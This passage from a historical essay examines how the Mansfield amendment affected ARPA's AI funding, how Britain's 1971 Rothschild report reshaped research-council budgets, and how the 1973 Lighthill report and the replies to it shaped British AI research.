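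The armed forces were eventually worse off too. Fewer new PhDs went to work in the defence industry. In the areas of technology most exposed to the cuts, defence patents that drew on science increased at first and then went into a long decline. One would expect this sequence if scientists who moved to industry took useful ideas with them while universities produced fewer new ones. A study of military technology in the mid-1970s could therefore have found the cuts harmless or even beneficial.

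The comparison with peers accounts for problems that affected all young scientists, such as the general shortage of university posts, but it accounts less well for problems specific to Pentagon-funded fields. The Pentagon was the most important funder of the physical sciences and engineering, so if demand for physicists fell for some other reason, the fall would look partly like an effect of the Pentagon's retreat. Patents are also an incomplete measure of military technology because much of it is secret.

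The results count against Mansfield's remark that a lower total would be no calamity, at least if research and trained scientists are the standard. They are weaker evidence about his main proposal, that civilian agencies should be the chief supporters of university science. The country did not properly test that arrangement, because those agencies did not replace all the Pentagon's money. The study also measures the effects of the whole retreat, and only part of the damage, probably not the largest part, can be attributed to section 203.

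### ARPA's research on artificial intelligence

Histories of artificial intelligence (AI) often list the amendment among the field's setbacks. ARPA had been the main American sponsor of AI since 1962, when it set up an office for computing research. *Man and Machine* (2013), citing the National Research Council, calls the amendment a "significant blow" that put the agency under pressure to fund only "mission-oriented direct research". The quoted words appear in the council's history, but there they describe the effects of the Lighthill report of 1973 and of a Pentagon panel that followed it.

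There is better evidence that the amendment changed the conditions attached to the money. In the 1960s ARPA's directors had rarely interfered with their programme managers, who had largely left researchers alone. Project MAC, a computing project at MIT, spent about a third of its $2.3 million a year on AI with few specific objectives. After 1969 Lawrence Roberts, who had just become head of the computing office, and his successors had to justify AI research by its immediate use to the military. The council writes that the amendment quickly reduced some of the military's support for basic research, and that the Pentagon moved several of its basic programmes in computer science to the NSF.

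The evidence for a cut in ARPA's AI budget is much weaker. ARPA did not reject any of its 403 projects under section 203. According to the council, funding for Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford, the three leading university centres, "did not cease or even diminish much", but demand for interim reports and tangible results grew. The council gives no yearly figures for the 1970s, so a modest fall is possible.

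ARPA started a large new AI programme at a time when the amendment was supposedly doing the field serious damage. In 1971 Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years to developing computers that could understand continuous speech. That was about four times what Project MAC had spent on AI each year. A National Academy of Sciences committee under John Pierce, the chairman of ALPAC, had advised against the programme. By Roberts's account, Pierce thought it impossible for a computer to understand human speech. Roberts wanted a system that could understand any speaker and had a vocabulary of 10,000 words, but his own advisers persuaded him to settle for 1,000 words, a few speakers and a quiet room.

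Roberts also had his own reasons for tighter control. In 1969 he made AI a formal programme with its own budget line, which officials and Congress could then question. If ARPA's director was right about the 1967–68 review, the agency had begun to demand military relevance well before Congress did, so the amendment was not the only cause. The director did, however, have an interest in telling a congressional committee this.

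The speech programme shows how the new conditions could harm even a project that had enough money. Carnegie Mellon's HARPY system came closest to the goals and may have exceeded them, but the programme's managers had not settled in advance how to test the results. Some ARPA managers judged the programme a failure, and the agency ended it without the planned second five years. J.C.R. Licklider, the first head of the computing office, thought it had met its main objectives but lacked a "conspicuously good demonstrable device". As graduate students at Carnegie Mellon, James and Janet Baker had worked on recognising speech from statistics instead of rules of English. In 1982 they founded Dragon Systems, whose dictation program led the commercial market by the late 1990s.

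## The Rothschild report of 1971 and the customer–contractor principle

In 1971 Lord Rothschild, who headed the British Cabinet's policy staff, proposed that government departments take over part of the budgets of three research councils and use the money to commission the research they needed. Mansfield had wanted the opposite shift in the United States, with universities depending less on a mission agency and more on a civilian science foundation. Both men were arguing about who should choose and pay for research, and neither claimed that the research was bad.

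### A quarrel over farm research

Victor Rothschild had done biological research at Cambridge, chaired the Agricultural Research Council from 1948 to 1958, and then coordinated research for the oil company Royal Dutch Shell. Edward Heath, the Conservative prime minister, chose him to run the Central Policy Review Staff, a small unit that advised the Cabinet and became known as the Think Tank.

Parker (2016), who worked for much of his career as a scientist in the Ministry of Agriculture and its successor, traces the inquiry to a dispute over agricultural research in *The Rothschild report (1971) and the purpose of government-funded R&D*. An act of 1956 had moved control of this research from the ministry to the Agricultural Research Council, and by the 1960s the ministry was complaining that the council took too little notice of farmers' needs. In 1970 a committee of officials proposed to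 put the council under the ministry. The Council for Scientific Policy, which advised the government on civil science, responded with a study under Sir Frederick Dainton. Ministers expected scientists to object to the officials' plan, so they asked Rothschild to look at the question too. As with machine translation, the review followed dissatisfaction within government. Rothschild himself had drawn attention to the Agricultural Research Council's weak links with farmers when he was its chairman.

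The Think Tank had no formal part in the work. Rothschild did it himself with help from one member of his staff, and by one account the Cabinet secretary refused to let the report appear under the unit's name. Rothschild also collected little evidence. Thatcher told MPs in December 1971 that she knew of no Medical Research Council scientist who had given him any, although he had thanked the council's chairman and secretary for their help (Hansard, the official record of Parliament, 1971). The Earl of Bessborough, a former junior science minister who supported the report, admitted in a Lords debate in early 1972, recorded in Hansard, that an in-depth study might have taken three years.

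The government released the report on 24 November 1971 (Hansard, 1971) in a Green Paper, a document that sets out proposals for consultation. *A framework for Government research and development* (UK Government, 1971, Cmnd 4814) contains a short memorandum by ministers, Rothschild's 27 pages and Dainton's longer report. Dainton also wanted closer ties between councils and departments, but he proposed putting departmental officials on the councils' committees and a strong board above all the councils. In their memorandum, ministers accepted Rothschild's customer–contractor principle and left the rest open to discussion.

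### The principle and the money

Rothschild applied his principle to all government-funded applied research. He separated applied from basic research by purpose alone and dismissed finer distinctions. A department would decide what it needed, find a laboratory willing and able to do the work, and pay for it. He thought that even distinguished scientists were less able to judge the nation's needs than the people responsible for meeting them.

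Few officials could specify a research project without help, so each department would have a chief scientist to advise them on what to buy and how much to spend. A separate "controller" would manage the supply of research, including the department's own laboratories. Rothschild avoided the title "chief scientific adviser" because he wanted the chief scientist to be closely involved in these decisions rather than give general scientific advice. He wrote that departments "do not need scientific support but applied R&D".

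Rothschild's customer–contractor principle was more or less how Shell worked. The heads of Shell's industrial divisions were the customers, even for research in the company's own laboratories, and senior scientists helped them work out what to ask for. Shell also allowed an extra 11 per cent for general research in relevant areas, beyond what the customers had ordered. Rothschild proposed a 10 per cent surcharge on government contracts for the same purpose.

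The most contentious part of the report was a table showing how much money each council would lose. Rothschild proposed to move 77 per cent of the Agricultural Research Council's money, half of the Natural Environment Research Council's and a quarter of the Medical Research Council's. For agriculture this meant £14.5 million of £18.7 million, and for medicine £5.6 million, according to the science writer Bernard Dixon in the Spectator (1971). Most of the money would go to the departments responsible for agriculture, the environment and health. Rothschild exempted the Science Research Council because it mainly supported pure science, and the social science council because it was still new. Soon afterwards, the Science Research Council ordered Lighthill's review of artificial intelligence.

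He never explained these percentages. Airey Neave, who chaired the Commons Select Committee on Science and Technology, said in a debate (Hansard, 1973) that his committee had questioned many witnesses without discovering the arithmetic behind them, and wondered whether it was "a divine inspiration". Ten years before the report, an official committee had estimated that about 55 per cent of the councils' spending went on applied research. Rothschild's transfers were only about 25 per cent of the total, so by his own principle he may have moved too little. He later said that a tolerance of 15 per cent either way had been left out of the published version by mistake.

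Ministers announced their decisions on 19 July 1972 (Hansard, 1972) in a white paper, *Framework for Government research and development* (UK Government, 1972). It kept the principle, the chief scientists and the transfers. It reduced the agricultural transfer to £10 million, or 53 per cent of the agricultural council's budget, but left the medical one almost unchanged at £5.5 million. Parker puts the overall reduction in transfers at around 30 per cent, so the environment council's transfer must have been reduced as well. Later figures for its geologists suggest that the environment council had lost about £7.5 million by 1975–76, at the prices of the time.

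Rothschild had wanted to bar the councils from refusing a department's contract unless they had good reasons that the department accepted. He later abandoned the idea, and the white paper let them refuse. The transfers began in April 1973 and took three years. Each department first had to appoint its scientific staff, and ministers expected departments to spend the money with the councils that had lost it. The reform therefore worked by changing the annual budgets, so that money that had gone to the councils through the Department of Education and Science now went to other departments, which could in time spend it elsewhere.

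### Accountability against independence

The Times printed more than 120 letters on the Green Paper. *Rothschild reversed* records that the government received over 400 submissions, with 58 per cent opposing Rothschild's proposals and 26 per cent supporting them. These responses may have helped reduce the sums, but ministers had already accepted the principle. Neave's committee complained that ministers had promised consultation and then ruled out discussion of the main point. By Neave's account, the government replied that some Green Papers were more open to consultation than others.

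Rothschild argued for accountability. He said later that he did not think the councils had failed, but he wanted somebody with a practical responsibility to approve the spending of public money on practical research. Bessborough added that the government and Parliament did not approve the councils' programmes in advance and only read about them afterwards. To illustrate the resulting imbalance, he repeated Rothschild's figures for one year in the late 1960s: £867,000 for molecular biology, £57,000 for dental research and £14,000 for research on ageing.

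Two other peers interrupted him. Lord Avebury said that a witness had since corrected the figure for ageing to one many times larger. Lord Shackleton asked whether molecular biology might have some bearing on ageing. Shackleton had found the scientists' best argument, which is that work no health official would think of ordering may turn out to serve patients. But that argument does not settle how much of a medical budget should go to ageing, or whether scientists alone should decide.

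Scientists argued that researchers had to be free to follow hunches, that other countries had copied the councils, and that nobody could separate pure from applied work. Dixon suspected that many of them had not read the report, because it left basic research alone. He still thought the medical transfer would cut into work that nobody could do to order, and asked whether Whitehall could put "the secret of cancer" out to tender. He favoured trying the scheme in some areas but not others. The Spectator later remarked that the controversy had mainly shown how little anyone knew about whether scientists needed freedom to be creative.

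The sums were small compared with the argument over them. Lord Kennet, for the Labour opposition, calculated that a quarter of the councils' money was 1½ per cent of all British spending on research and development. He called this "financial peanuts but not political or scientific peanuts". Bessborough said that Harvey Brooks, who had sent Pierce's plea for computational linguistics to the president of the US National Academy of Sciences, thought the proposals mild by American standards.

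### The Haldane principle

Many critics accused Rothschild of breaking the Haldane principle. The principle dated only from the 1960s, although Dixon described it in 1971 as more than fifty years old. Edgerton (2018) points out in *Haldane principle's centenary is a good time to bury its myth* that even Harry Melville, who ran the Department of Scientific and Industrial Research, the first research council, did not mention it in his 1962 history of the department.

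Haldane's 1918 report recommended that the Medical Research Council be partly independent, on the model of Melville's department. But Haldane understood that ministries did most government research for their own purposes, and he wanted councils to do a different kind of work alongside them.

Edgerton shows that even the politicians who introduced the phrase disagreed about its meaning. In February 1964 the Labour MP Austen Albu mocked the Conservatives for discovering a principle that all research in support of government policy must take place in independent establishments. Later that year Lord Hailsham used it to mean control by an independent council of "industrialists, scientists and other eminent persons". Neither version left the choice of research to scientists alone.

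Rothschild went back to Haldane's text and concluded that it had "little or no bearing" on government research in the 1970s, but he did not challenge the principle's age. Parker thinks he must have known that Hailsham had recently promoted Haldane's views to a principle, though he never mentioned it. The journal Nature, which often sided with the scientists, also dismissed the principle as a relic of the past. The two sides respected or rejected the principle for its supposed age, though it was less than ten years old.

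Edgerton's finding refutes the argument from tradition, but the councils did choose their own projects in 1971, whatever Haldane had written, and scientists could still defend that independence on its merits. Rothschild's principle also had a longer history than its critics suggested. Between the wars the armed forces had run their research under "user control", which Edgerton considers the same principle under another name. By 1972 departments were already commissioning about five-sixths of the government's £645 million of research and development.

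### Why the medical money went back

The Department of Health and Social Security became the main customer for medical research, and it appeared well prepared. Davies (2017) found in *Organisation and Policy for Research and Development* that the health department's research budget grew in real terms from almost nothing in 1961 to a peak in 1976. Much of it went on studies of health and social services. From 1967 the department required every such project to have a customer among its own officials, four years before Rothschild proposed the rule for the whole government.

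The department, however, hardly acted as a customer with the council's money. In *Rothschild reversed*, Davies traces this to a 1973 agreement between the two bodies. The department promised to spend all the transferred money with the council and to keep the council's income fairly steady, while the council kept the final say on scientific policy. The department could place "specific" commissions, which defined what it wanted, or "broad" ones, which left the choice to the council, but broad commissions were to be the norm. It also set up a panel to represent its interests in medical research, but gave the panel almost nothing to decide and abolished it in 1977.

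When the government's auditor looked at the results that year, the council had accepted commissions worth £10.4 million from government departments, 97 per cent of it from the health departments. Only two of the health commissions were specific, and together they were worth £110,000, about 1 per cent of the total.

Several of the people involved later blamed the department's lack of expertise. Rothschild spoke of its lower intellectual reputation. Douglas Black, its chief scientist in the mid-1970s, recalled that nobody there, including himself, could think of enough specific commissions to spend the £5 million. But the department had ideas before the reform and made little use of them afterwards. In July 1971 Richard Cohen, who ran its research, had listed subjects that the council was neglecting, including immunisation, nutrition, kidney dialysis and epidemiology. He had also proposed that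 the department take over half the council's spending on public health, clinical medicine and social medicine.

Davies attributes this to senior doctors' loyalty to one another. Doctors negotiated the 1973 agreement and told the department's administrators only when they had finished. Cohen had spent 14 years working for the council. Black had opposed the Green Paper and had given evidence to MPs on the council's behalf. He still chaired one of the council's boards while he was helping to settle the department's terms. In his private papers he wrote that his contribution to the scheme had been "showing that it didn't work". His successor, Arthur Buller, described himself as a believer in the council and wanted to give the money back.

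In an early draft of its reply to the Green Paper, the council accepted that departments could properly influence some kinds of applied research. In the final version, it described all its work as one indivisible programme of "biomedical research", to which the customer–contractor principle could not sensibly apply. Davies points out that agricultural scientists could have made the same claim.

James Gowans, the council's secretary, asked for the money back in April 1977. In 1979 the Commons Committee of Public Accounts found that the department had largely handed the customer's job to the contractor, and suggested ending the commissions if they added nothing of substance. Patrick Nairne, the department's senior official, had defended the system before the committee. But the new Conservative government was cutting spending, and because the department had promised to protect the council's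 income, the department's other research would have borne more of the cuts. In November 1979 ministers decided to return the money. On 1 April 1981 all £13.9 million went back to the science budget, and the council's budget rose by 20 per cent. The council promised to do more research on health services in return, but it did not set up a grants committee for the subject until 1986.

Davies has strong archival evidence about the 1973 agreement but only infers Nairne's reasons in 1979. Maurice Kogan and Mary Henkel, who studied the department's research organisation from the inside in the 1970s, thought the council won because it had more scientific authority. The two explanations are closer than Davies suggests, since doctors who respected the council's authority would naturally leave the decisions to it. On either account, the department barely tried to commission medical research, so the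 reversal is poor evidence that a health department cannot do so.

### A geological map without a customer

The medical reform was easy to undo because the council had kept most of its programmes going. The national geological survey could not do the same. *Rothschild and the impact on the funding of the BGS* (Allen, 2003) describes what happened to it. The survey, then called the Institute of Geological Sciences, belonged to the Natural Environment Research Council. It already did work for customers before Rothschild's report, such as measuring sand and gravel for the Department of the Environment. The science budget paid for work of more general use, such as geological maps and the survey of the seabed around Britain.

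By 1976 the survey had lost £4.049 million of this money to departments, 54 per cent of its council's total loss. In 1976–77 outside customers controlled 87 per cent of the survey's budget.

The government had transferred the money without the programmes, so each department could decide which work it wanted. The Department of Industry received so much that it had to consider paying for the seabed maps, though its advisers could not see what use they were to it. It agreed to cover 85 per cent of the cost. No single department would pay for the geological map of Britain, so the council formed a consortium with three departments, in which it paid 60 per cent and they paid the rest. The consortium collapsed in 1981, and the mapping programme lost 40 per cent of its funding. Mapping had been the survey's main purpose in the mid-1960s, but by 1979 it took up only 12 per cent of the scientific staff's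 effort.

Rothschild assumed that every piece of applied research had a customer. A national geological map has many users, but none needs it enough to pay for all of it. His 10 per cent surcharge might have covered some work of this kind, but the departments refused to pay it.

Sir Kingsley Dunham, the survey's director until the end of 1975, wrote of "the Rothschild tragedy", although he had liked the original idea and thought it could have given earth science its proper place in government. He blamed the way ministers had divided the money, which he thought gave far too much to the industry department and far too little to the environment department.

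The survey grew at first. In 1979 it had 1,200 posts and a budget of nearly £22 million, both the highest it reached as the Institute of Geological Sciences. The departments then cut back, and its income from them fell from £23.9 million in 1980–81 to £15.2 million four years later, in 1984–85 prices. The survey planned to reduce its staff from 1,093 to 919, and posts disappeared with little regard to which skills it needed. The government elected in 1979 made these cuts, but Rothschild's reform had left the survey dependent on customers who could cut its income at short notice. Its own council made up little of the loss. Allen, whose history the survey itself published, also sees benefits, because the survey learned to win contracts and balance its accounts, which helped it survive two government reviews in the 1990s.

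In 1983 the body that advised on the research councils' budgets published a study of commissioned research. The study named the geological survey as one of three national programmes under threat, but its recommendations had no effect. A House of Lords committee later proposed a separate source of money for "strategic" research, meaning work of broad practical use with no single customer, according to The Scientist's *Britain Seeks Strategic Research Funds*.

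### How far Rothschild was right

Rothschild was right that nobody outside the research councils had to say what the councils' applied research was for. Parker credits him with making publicly funded research more accountable, and even the scientific journals that disliked his tone found this part of his case hard to answer. But he also held that government departments were the best judges of what the country needed, and that what the departments needed from scientists was research.

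Agriculture is the best test of his first claim, where the reform went further than in medicine and had only one main customer. In 1977 Lord Kennet told the Lords that people thought the reform had worked best in agriculture and least well for the environment council, which he believed dealt with six ministries. He had heard of a unit of ten researchers with five government customers (Hansard 1977).

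The peace in agriculture may partly have reflected how little had changed. The ministry's first chief scientists came from the council's own institutes and bought large programmes from their former colleagues. In 1981 Nature noted that the structure of the council's work had hardly changed since 1972. In the late 1980s Thatcher's government decided that industry should pay for research close to the market, and cut the ministry's research by about 30 per cent. Parker saw that industry had little interest in much of the discontinued work and took over only a limited amount of it. This is evidence against the ministry's judgement of farmers' needs, and also against the council's, because some of the projects descended from work that its institutes had chosen before 1972.

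Rothschild's second claim did more damage, in Parker's view. From the late 1980s the agriculture ministry replaced its large programmes with many small contracts. It roughly tripled its scientific staff to manage them, but its scientists still had little time to work out what the results meant for policy or to advise ministers. In the 1990s the ministry faced the crisis over BSE, or mad cow disease, and the official inquiry that followed dealt at length with how scientists should advise ministers. Departments then brought back the chief scientific advisers whom Rothschild had not wanted. Parker took part in these events, and part of the blame belongs elsewhere. The small contracts came more than 15 years after the report, with new government-wide rules on managing contractors, and under the 1972 white paper the ministry's chief scientist was already supposed to advise on policy.

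Later governments reaffirmed the principle in 1979, 1987 and 1993, and when the health department returned its money, the agriculture ministry said it wanted to extend the principle, not weaken it. Over the following decades, though, departments spent less on research and the councils spent more, and Parker concludes that the transfers were reversed long ago. Even so, almost 40 years after the Green Paper, the head of one council wrote to the government's chief scientific adviser to ask for the money back.

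## The Lighthill report of 1973 on artificial intelligence

Rothschild left the Science Research Council (SRC) out of his transfers, but the council had its own doubts about one field it supported, artificial intelligence. It was receiving more and more applications for AI work, and its chairman, Brian Flowers, asked James Lighthill for a personal view of the subject. Lighthill was a professor of applied mathematics at Cambridge, famous for his work on fluid dynamics, and had never worked on AI. He finished his survey in July 1972, and early the next year the SRC printed it with four replies in *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

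### Why the council asked an outsider

The two main British groups were at Edinburgh and Sussex. Donald Michie, a wartime codebreaker, had started the Edinburgh group in 1963. He persuaded the psychologist Richard Gregory and the chemist Christopher Longuet-Higgins to join him in a new department, which a large SRC grant helped to fund. Michie wanted to find out how to build intelligent robots, while the other two wanted to use computers to understand the mind. They also quarrelled over administration and access to the computers, as Bushell (2025) recounts in *Brain boxes*, and Gregory left for Bristol in 1970. Jim Howe, who took over Gregory's group, writes in *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University* (Howe, 2007) that the SRC learned of the discord and reacted by inviting Lighthill to review the field.

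Michie also wanted the council to buy a DEC System 10, an expensive American computer that most AI researchers in the United States used. With the same machine, a British group could run American programs and programming languages as soon as they appeared. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, thought no British group would get far without one. Michie admitted that having to import it was embarrassing, and proposed a project to develop AI software for British computers. The project could be fully under way by about 1977.

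A panel of computer specialists had recently recommended that the SRC give AI special encouragement. But nearly everyone in Britain who knew the field well either would have benefited from more funding for it or had taken part in the Edinburgh quarrel, so the SRC had good reason to ask an outsider.

*What is science for?* (Agar, 2020) uses Lighthill's papers to show that the SRC had given him a preliminary steer on the direction of the report. Flowers was writing to him by September 1971, two months before the government published Rothschild's customer–contractor principle. In 1972 the council also planned a group, chaired by Flowers, that was to include Lighthill, Sutherland and the Cambridge computer scientist Roger Needham, but nobody from Edinburgh. Because of the steer, the SRC could not fairly treat the report as independent confirmation of its doubts. The steer does not prove that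 Lighthill wrote what the council wanted, however, and his conclusions fit opinions he had held for years.

Lighthill worked on the report for 39 days and charged £491.40, whereas Pierce's committee had taken about two years over machine translation. Lighthill read the literature and talked or wrote to researchers, but he ran no tests and cited very few specific papers. He presented the report as a lay person's impression after two months. Michie complained that Lighthill had not asked the leading Americans for their views, and that they were on his list of about 50 people only because he had read their work. Lighthill had also removed all his specific comments on British research from the published version, so Michie could not tell whether the harsh verdict on robots applied to Edinburgh's. Michie implied that Lighthill had not asked to see the Edinburgh robots.

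### Automation, the brain and the bridge between them

Lighthill divided AI into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, which aimed to replace people in tasks such as reading print, recognising speech, translating, assembling products and proving theorems. Category C was computer-based study of the central nervous system, in which researchers built models to test theories of the brain and of human psychology. Category B was the "bridge" between them, which he also called "building robots". He used "robot" to mean any device or program that imitated human abilities without doing a useful job, so the category included programs that played chess or moved imaginary blocks around a table.

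Lighthill thought automation and the study of the brain were both worthwhile, though each had achieved less than its researchers had hoped. AI methods for automation had to compete with ordinary engineering, which had recently produced an aircraft landing system with a failure rate below one in ten million. For machine translation he relied on ALPAC, which had judged the translation market in Washington. He called it a careful review and said later work had not shaken its conclusion. He did not mention that the US Air Force had put Systran into service in 1970.

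Lighthill condemned the bridge category. He thought its only purpose was to supply ideas to the other two, automation and brain modelling, and that it was failing to do so. He also thought AI was not a single field without the bridge. He predicted that within 25 years automation would join control engineering and computing, brain modelling would join psychology and neurobiology, and the bridge would lose prestige and then money. He made no costed recommendations and left decisions on grants to the SRC's boards and committees.

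Parts of Lighthill's case were weak. He suggested that men built robots to make up for being unable to bear children, though he admitted that this was highly uncertain. Sutherland answered that a scientist's unconscious motives have nothing to do with the value of the work. Lighthill also quoted letters from respected scientists who expected an all-purpose intelligence in the 1980s and machines cleverer than people by 2000. These forecasts gave good reason to distrust the scientists who made them, but they were weak evidence about what the research had found.

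Lighthill's map may have come from Michie. In a 1964 survey for the SRC, Michie drew the field as a dumbbell, with automation at one end, brain research at the other and a bridge marked with a question mark between them. Agar thinks the two pictures are so similar that Lighthill must have copied Michie's, directly or indirectly.

### The combinatorial explosion

Lighthill's main technical argument was that researchers had underestimated the combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in the number of possibilities as a problem gets larger. A program that can choose among ten moves at each step of a puzzle has 10 possible sequences after one step, 100 after two and 1,000 after three. In general, *n* choices at each of *r* steps give *n* to the power *r* sequences. The table shows how long a computer would need to check them all at a million a second, and how many would remain if a rule of thumb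 left only two moves worth trying at each step.

| Steps | Sequences with ten choices | Time to check them | Sequences with two choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 million | 1 second | 64 |
| 12 | 1 million million | about 12 days | 4,096 |
| 18 | 1 million million million | about 32,000 years | 262,144 |

A computer a thousand times faster could look only three steps further in the same time. This is why Lighthill wrote that the combinatorial explosion quickly cancelled out the benefit of more powerful computers.

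AI researchers call such a rule of thumb a heuristic. In the example it reduces 32,000 years to about a quarter of a second, though it may also throw away the right answer. Lighthill accepted that heuristics worked, but he pointed out that people had to supply them from their knowledge of the particular problem. The best chess programs of 1972 played at the level of English county club players. Human players had devised the formula these programs used to judge positions, and the computer added only speed and reliability. DENDRAL, a program that worked out the structure of chemical compounds, succeeded because its designers had put in a great deal of detailed chemistry. A general-purpose program would need such knowledge about everything, and the number of ways to combine its facts would also explode.

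Lighthill tested this argument on the strongest counterexample he knew, a program by Terry Winograd at MIT that conversed in English about coloured blocks on an imaginary table. It obeyed commands, asked about ambiguous ones and answered questions about what it had done. Lighthill admired it greatly, but he noted that a large computer could barely manage a slow conversation about this tiny world. He expected the combinatorial explosion to defeat any attempt to extend the same methods to a much wider world.

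The arithmetic is correct, and it rules out solving large problems by blind search. It does not show that nobody could find general heuristics, or that a program could not learn its own. Sutherland thought drawing that further conclusion was "almost an act of faith", since nobody could yet know how far heuristics would go. Lighthill's evidence for it was that every general-purpose program so far had performed poorly, but those programs came from about 25 years' work by a small number of people.

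### The replies and the televised debate

Sutherland wanted the B to stand for basic research. He argued that its own aim was to discover the general principles that make intelligent behaviour possible, whether in a brain or a machine. It had also produced most of the programming languages and concepts that the rest of AI used. Although Sutherland was AI's main defender, his reply also contained arguments the SRC could use to save money. He said that British work of this kind was about seven years behind the best American laboratories, and that Britain had too few good researchers to justify spending a sum like £1 million at once. He recommended training young people in the United States, buying the American computer and supporting a few able individuals generously.

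Michie rejected Sutherland's low opinion of British AI. He compared robots to the wind tunnels that engineers use to test theories of flight. Aerodynamics, he wrote, is the link between aircraft design and the study of birds, not the building of wind tunnels. He argued that the equivalent theory of intelligence was still primitive and that robots were equipment for developing it.

The other two replies mostly supported Lighthill. Needham thought AI researchers claimed credit for many techniques that had originated elsewhere, and called AI "a rather pernicious label" for a mixture of activities. He also warned that it would be disastrous for the SRC to refuse support to everything with that label. Longuet-Higgins, Michie's former partner, agreed that the main value of AI was in explaining human thought, though he wanted more attention to the mind's software than to the brain's circuits. He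 proposed the name "cognitive science" for this work.

American researchers objected too. Agar records that Nils Nilsson of the Stanford Research Institute and ten others wrote to Flowers in May 1973. John McCarthy of Stanford, one of the founders of AI, set out the fullest objections in 1974 in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* (McCarthy). He argued that Lighthill's categories left out AI's main scientific task, studying how to represent information and solve problems independently of any application and of how brains do it. He added that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the start and usually used heuristics to reduce it. He also argued that Lighthill had missed a finding from experiments with chess programs, which usually lost because they had failed to examine the right line of play and only rarely because they had misjudged the final position.

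McCarthy conceded that AI had been only moderately successful and that much of it suffered from the "look ma, no hands" disease, in which someone makes a computer do something new and publishes the result without explaining how the program works. He lost a £250 bet that chess programs would be much stronger by 1978.

In June 1973 Lighthill debated McCarthy, Michie and Gregory at the Royal Institution in London, and the BBC televised the debate. The programme's title, *Professor Sir James Lighthill argues that The General-Purpose Robot is a Mirage*, favoured him, because nobody could produce a general-purpose robot and his opponents mainly wanted to defend a science. McCarthy's notes, *Outline of Debate Presentation* (1973), concentrate on that science. He planned to show that there were real questions about how intelligence works and that experiments could help answer them. One of his lines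 was "Would Lighthill advocate doing genetics on elephants?" Geneticists had learned a great deal from fruit flies, which are quick and cheap to breed, and McCarthy thought chess could serve AI in the same way.

The two men disagreed about what makes research worth doing. Agar shows that throughout his career Lighthill believed the best research was closely tied to practical problems. An obituarist reported that Lighthill delayed publishing a major paper on jet noise for 16 months to rewrite it for engine designers. He therefore had no sympathy for a science of intelligence with no application in view. The same belief should have made him more interested in Edinburgh, where Michie liked projects with industrial uses and had set up a company with Howe in 1969 to sell the group's programming language.

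### Who lost money and who kept it

Accounts of the report's effect differ. Alan Bundy, who came to Edinburgh as a young researcher in 1971, said in *The Lighthill Report on Artificial Intelligence* (Bundy, 2019) that the report drastically reduced AI funding in Britain and across the world. Bushell writes that British funding for basic AI research dried up quickly. In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh disputes the usual story of a worldwide "AI winter". He argues that the field grew steadily during the 1970s and that the real slump followed the boom of the 1980s. He cites a rise, apparently in the membership of an AI society, from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978.

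Both views can be right if the damage was mainly in Britain, because ARPA's funding for the leading American centres did not fall much. Bundy's claim about the whole world is therefore too strong, but the growth of the American field doesn't show that British researchers did well.

The losses at Edinburgh were uneven. In 1974 the university merged most of its AI research into one department and gave Michie a separate unit. His group's robot, Freddy II, could find the parts of a toy in a heap and assemble them, but the project ended in 1976. Williams, Galanos and Yang (2024), in *A Short History of the Early Years of Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh*, call the years after the report a lean time and note that the new department had only four academic staff by 1979.

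Work on automated reasoning survived and did well. Lighthill had classed theorem proving as automation, which left it less exposed to his criticism. Edinburgh researchers developed an influential version of Prolog, a programming language based on logic, and by 1977 had written a compiler for the DECsystem-10. They evidently had access to the American machine within a few years of the dispute over buying one. Howe's group continued to study how children learn by programming computers.

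The report did not cause everything that went wrong at Edinburgh. Gregory had left before Flowers approached Lighthill. Longuet-Higgins moved to Sussex in 1974 after years of quarrels, though Bushell thinks Longuet-Higgins's support for Lighthill probably hastened the move. Two leading theorists transferred to the university's computer science department in 1979, which shrank the AI department but did not end their research. Other departments, which had heavy teaching loads, had resented the AI group for teaching little and getting so much publicity. The university's own committee drew up the reorganisation, though it began work in the months after the report appeared.

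Lighthill claimed in 1982 that the changes after his report had "greatly helped AI work at Edinburgh to flourish" because they sidelined Michie. He was defending his own work, and a department with four academic staff was hardly flourishing. But the success of Prolog partly supports his claim, and a single department without its feuding founders may well have been a better place to work.

Neither Howe nor Williams and colleagues give the SRC's grants by year, so their accounts don't show how much funding British AI lost because of the report. The report's most likely effect was to stop the field from expanding. The SRC already doubted the field, but a panel had advised the council to encourage it, and Lighthill gave the council a reason to ignore that advice. Howe writes that the report caused a massive loss of confidence among British academics that lasted a decade. The SRC's successor planned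 no major new effort in the field until September 1982, when government money was about to return.

### Which claims held up

Lighthill was right about the general-purpose programs of 1972, and McCarthy's own complaints about the field support him. He was also right that nobody would build a general system with a large store of knowledge before the end of the century, though enthusiasts expected one in the 1980s.

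His forecasts about particular tasks were worse. He thought machine recognition of handwriting was "completely out of reach", but banks were using computers to read handwritten cheques in the 1990s. He wrote that the large sums spent on recognising ordinary speech had been "wholly wasted", a few years before HARPY met most of ARPA's goals. He doubted that translation programs would ever be versatile enough to sell, but the European Commission bought one in 1976. His prediction that AI would split up was partly right, because for some decades researchers in speech, vision and robotics developed separate methods. In the 2010s neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting millions of numerical connections, brought much of this work together again.

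Chess programs first supported his analysis and then contradicted it. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, combined enormous speed with a largely human-designed formula for judging positions. But in 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero, given only the rules, learned by playing against itself to beat one of the strongest conventional programs.

By 2026 a single AI model could converse on almost any subject, write software, translate, and prove theorems that had defeated mathematicians. The combinatorial explosion remains, since no computer can check every possible sentence or proof, but developers got round it by having the model learn its own heuristics. By training on a vast amount of text, the model learns which words are likely to come next, so it can concentrate on a few of the many thousands possible. In the example, this is like learning which two of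 the ten moves to try. Lighthill could still object that people wrote the text, but programmers no longer have to supply the knowledge for each subject separately, and that requirement was his main reason for thinking that general programs would fail.

He also underestimated what computing power could do. More power does little for a program that checks every possibility, but it lets a learning program train on far more data. In 1972 neither the computers nor the data were anywhere near the necessary scale, so a larger grant to Edinburgh would probably not have produced today's AI much sooner, though it might have given Britain more people ready to use the methods when they came.

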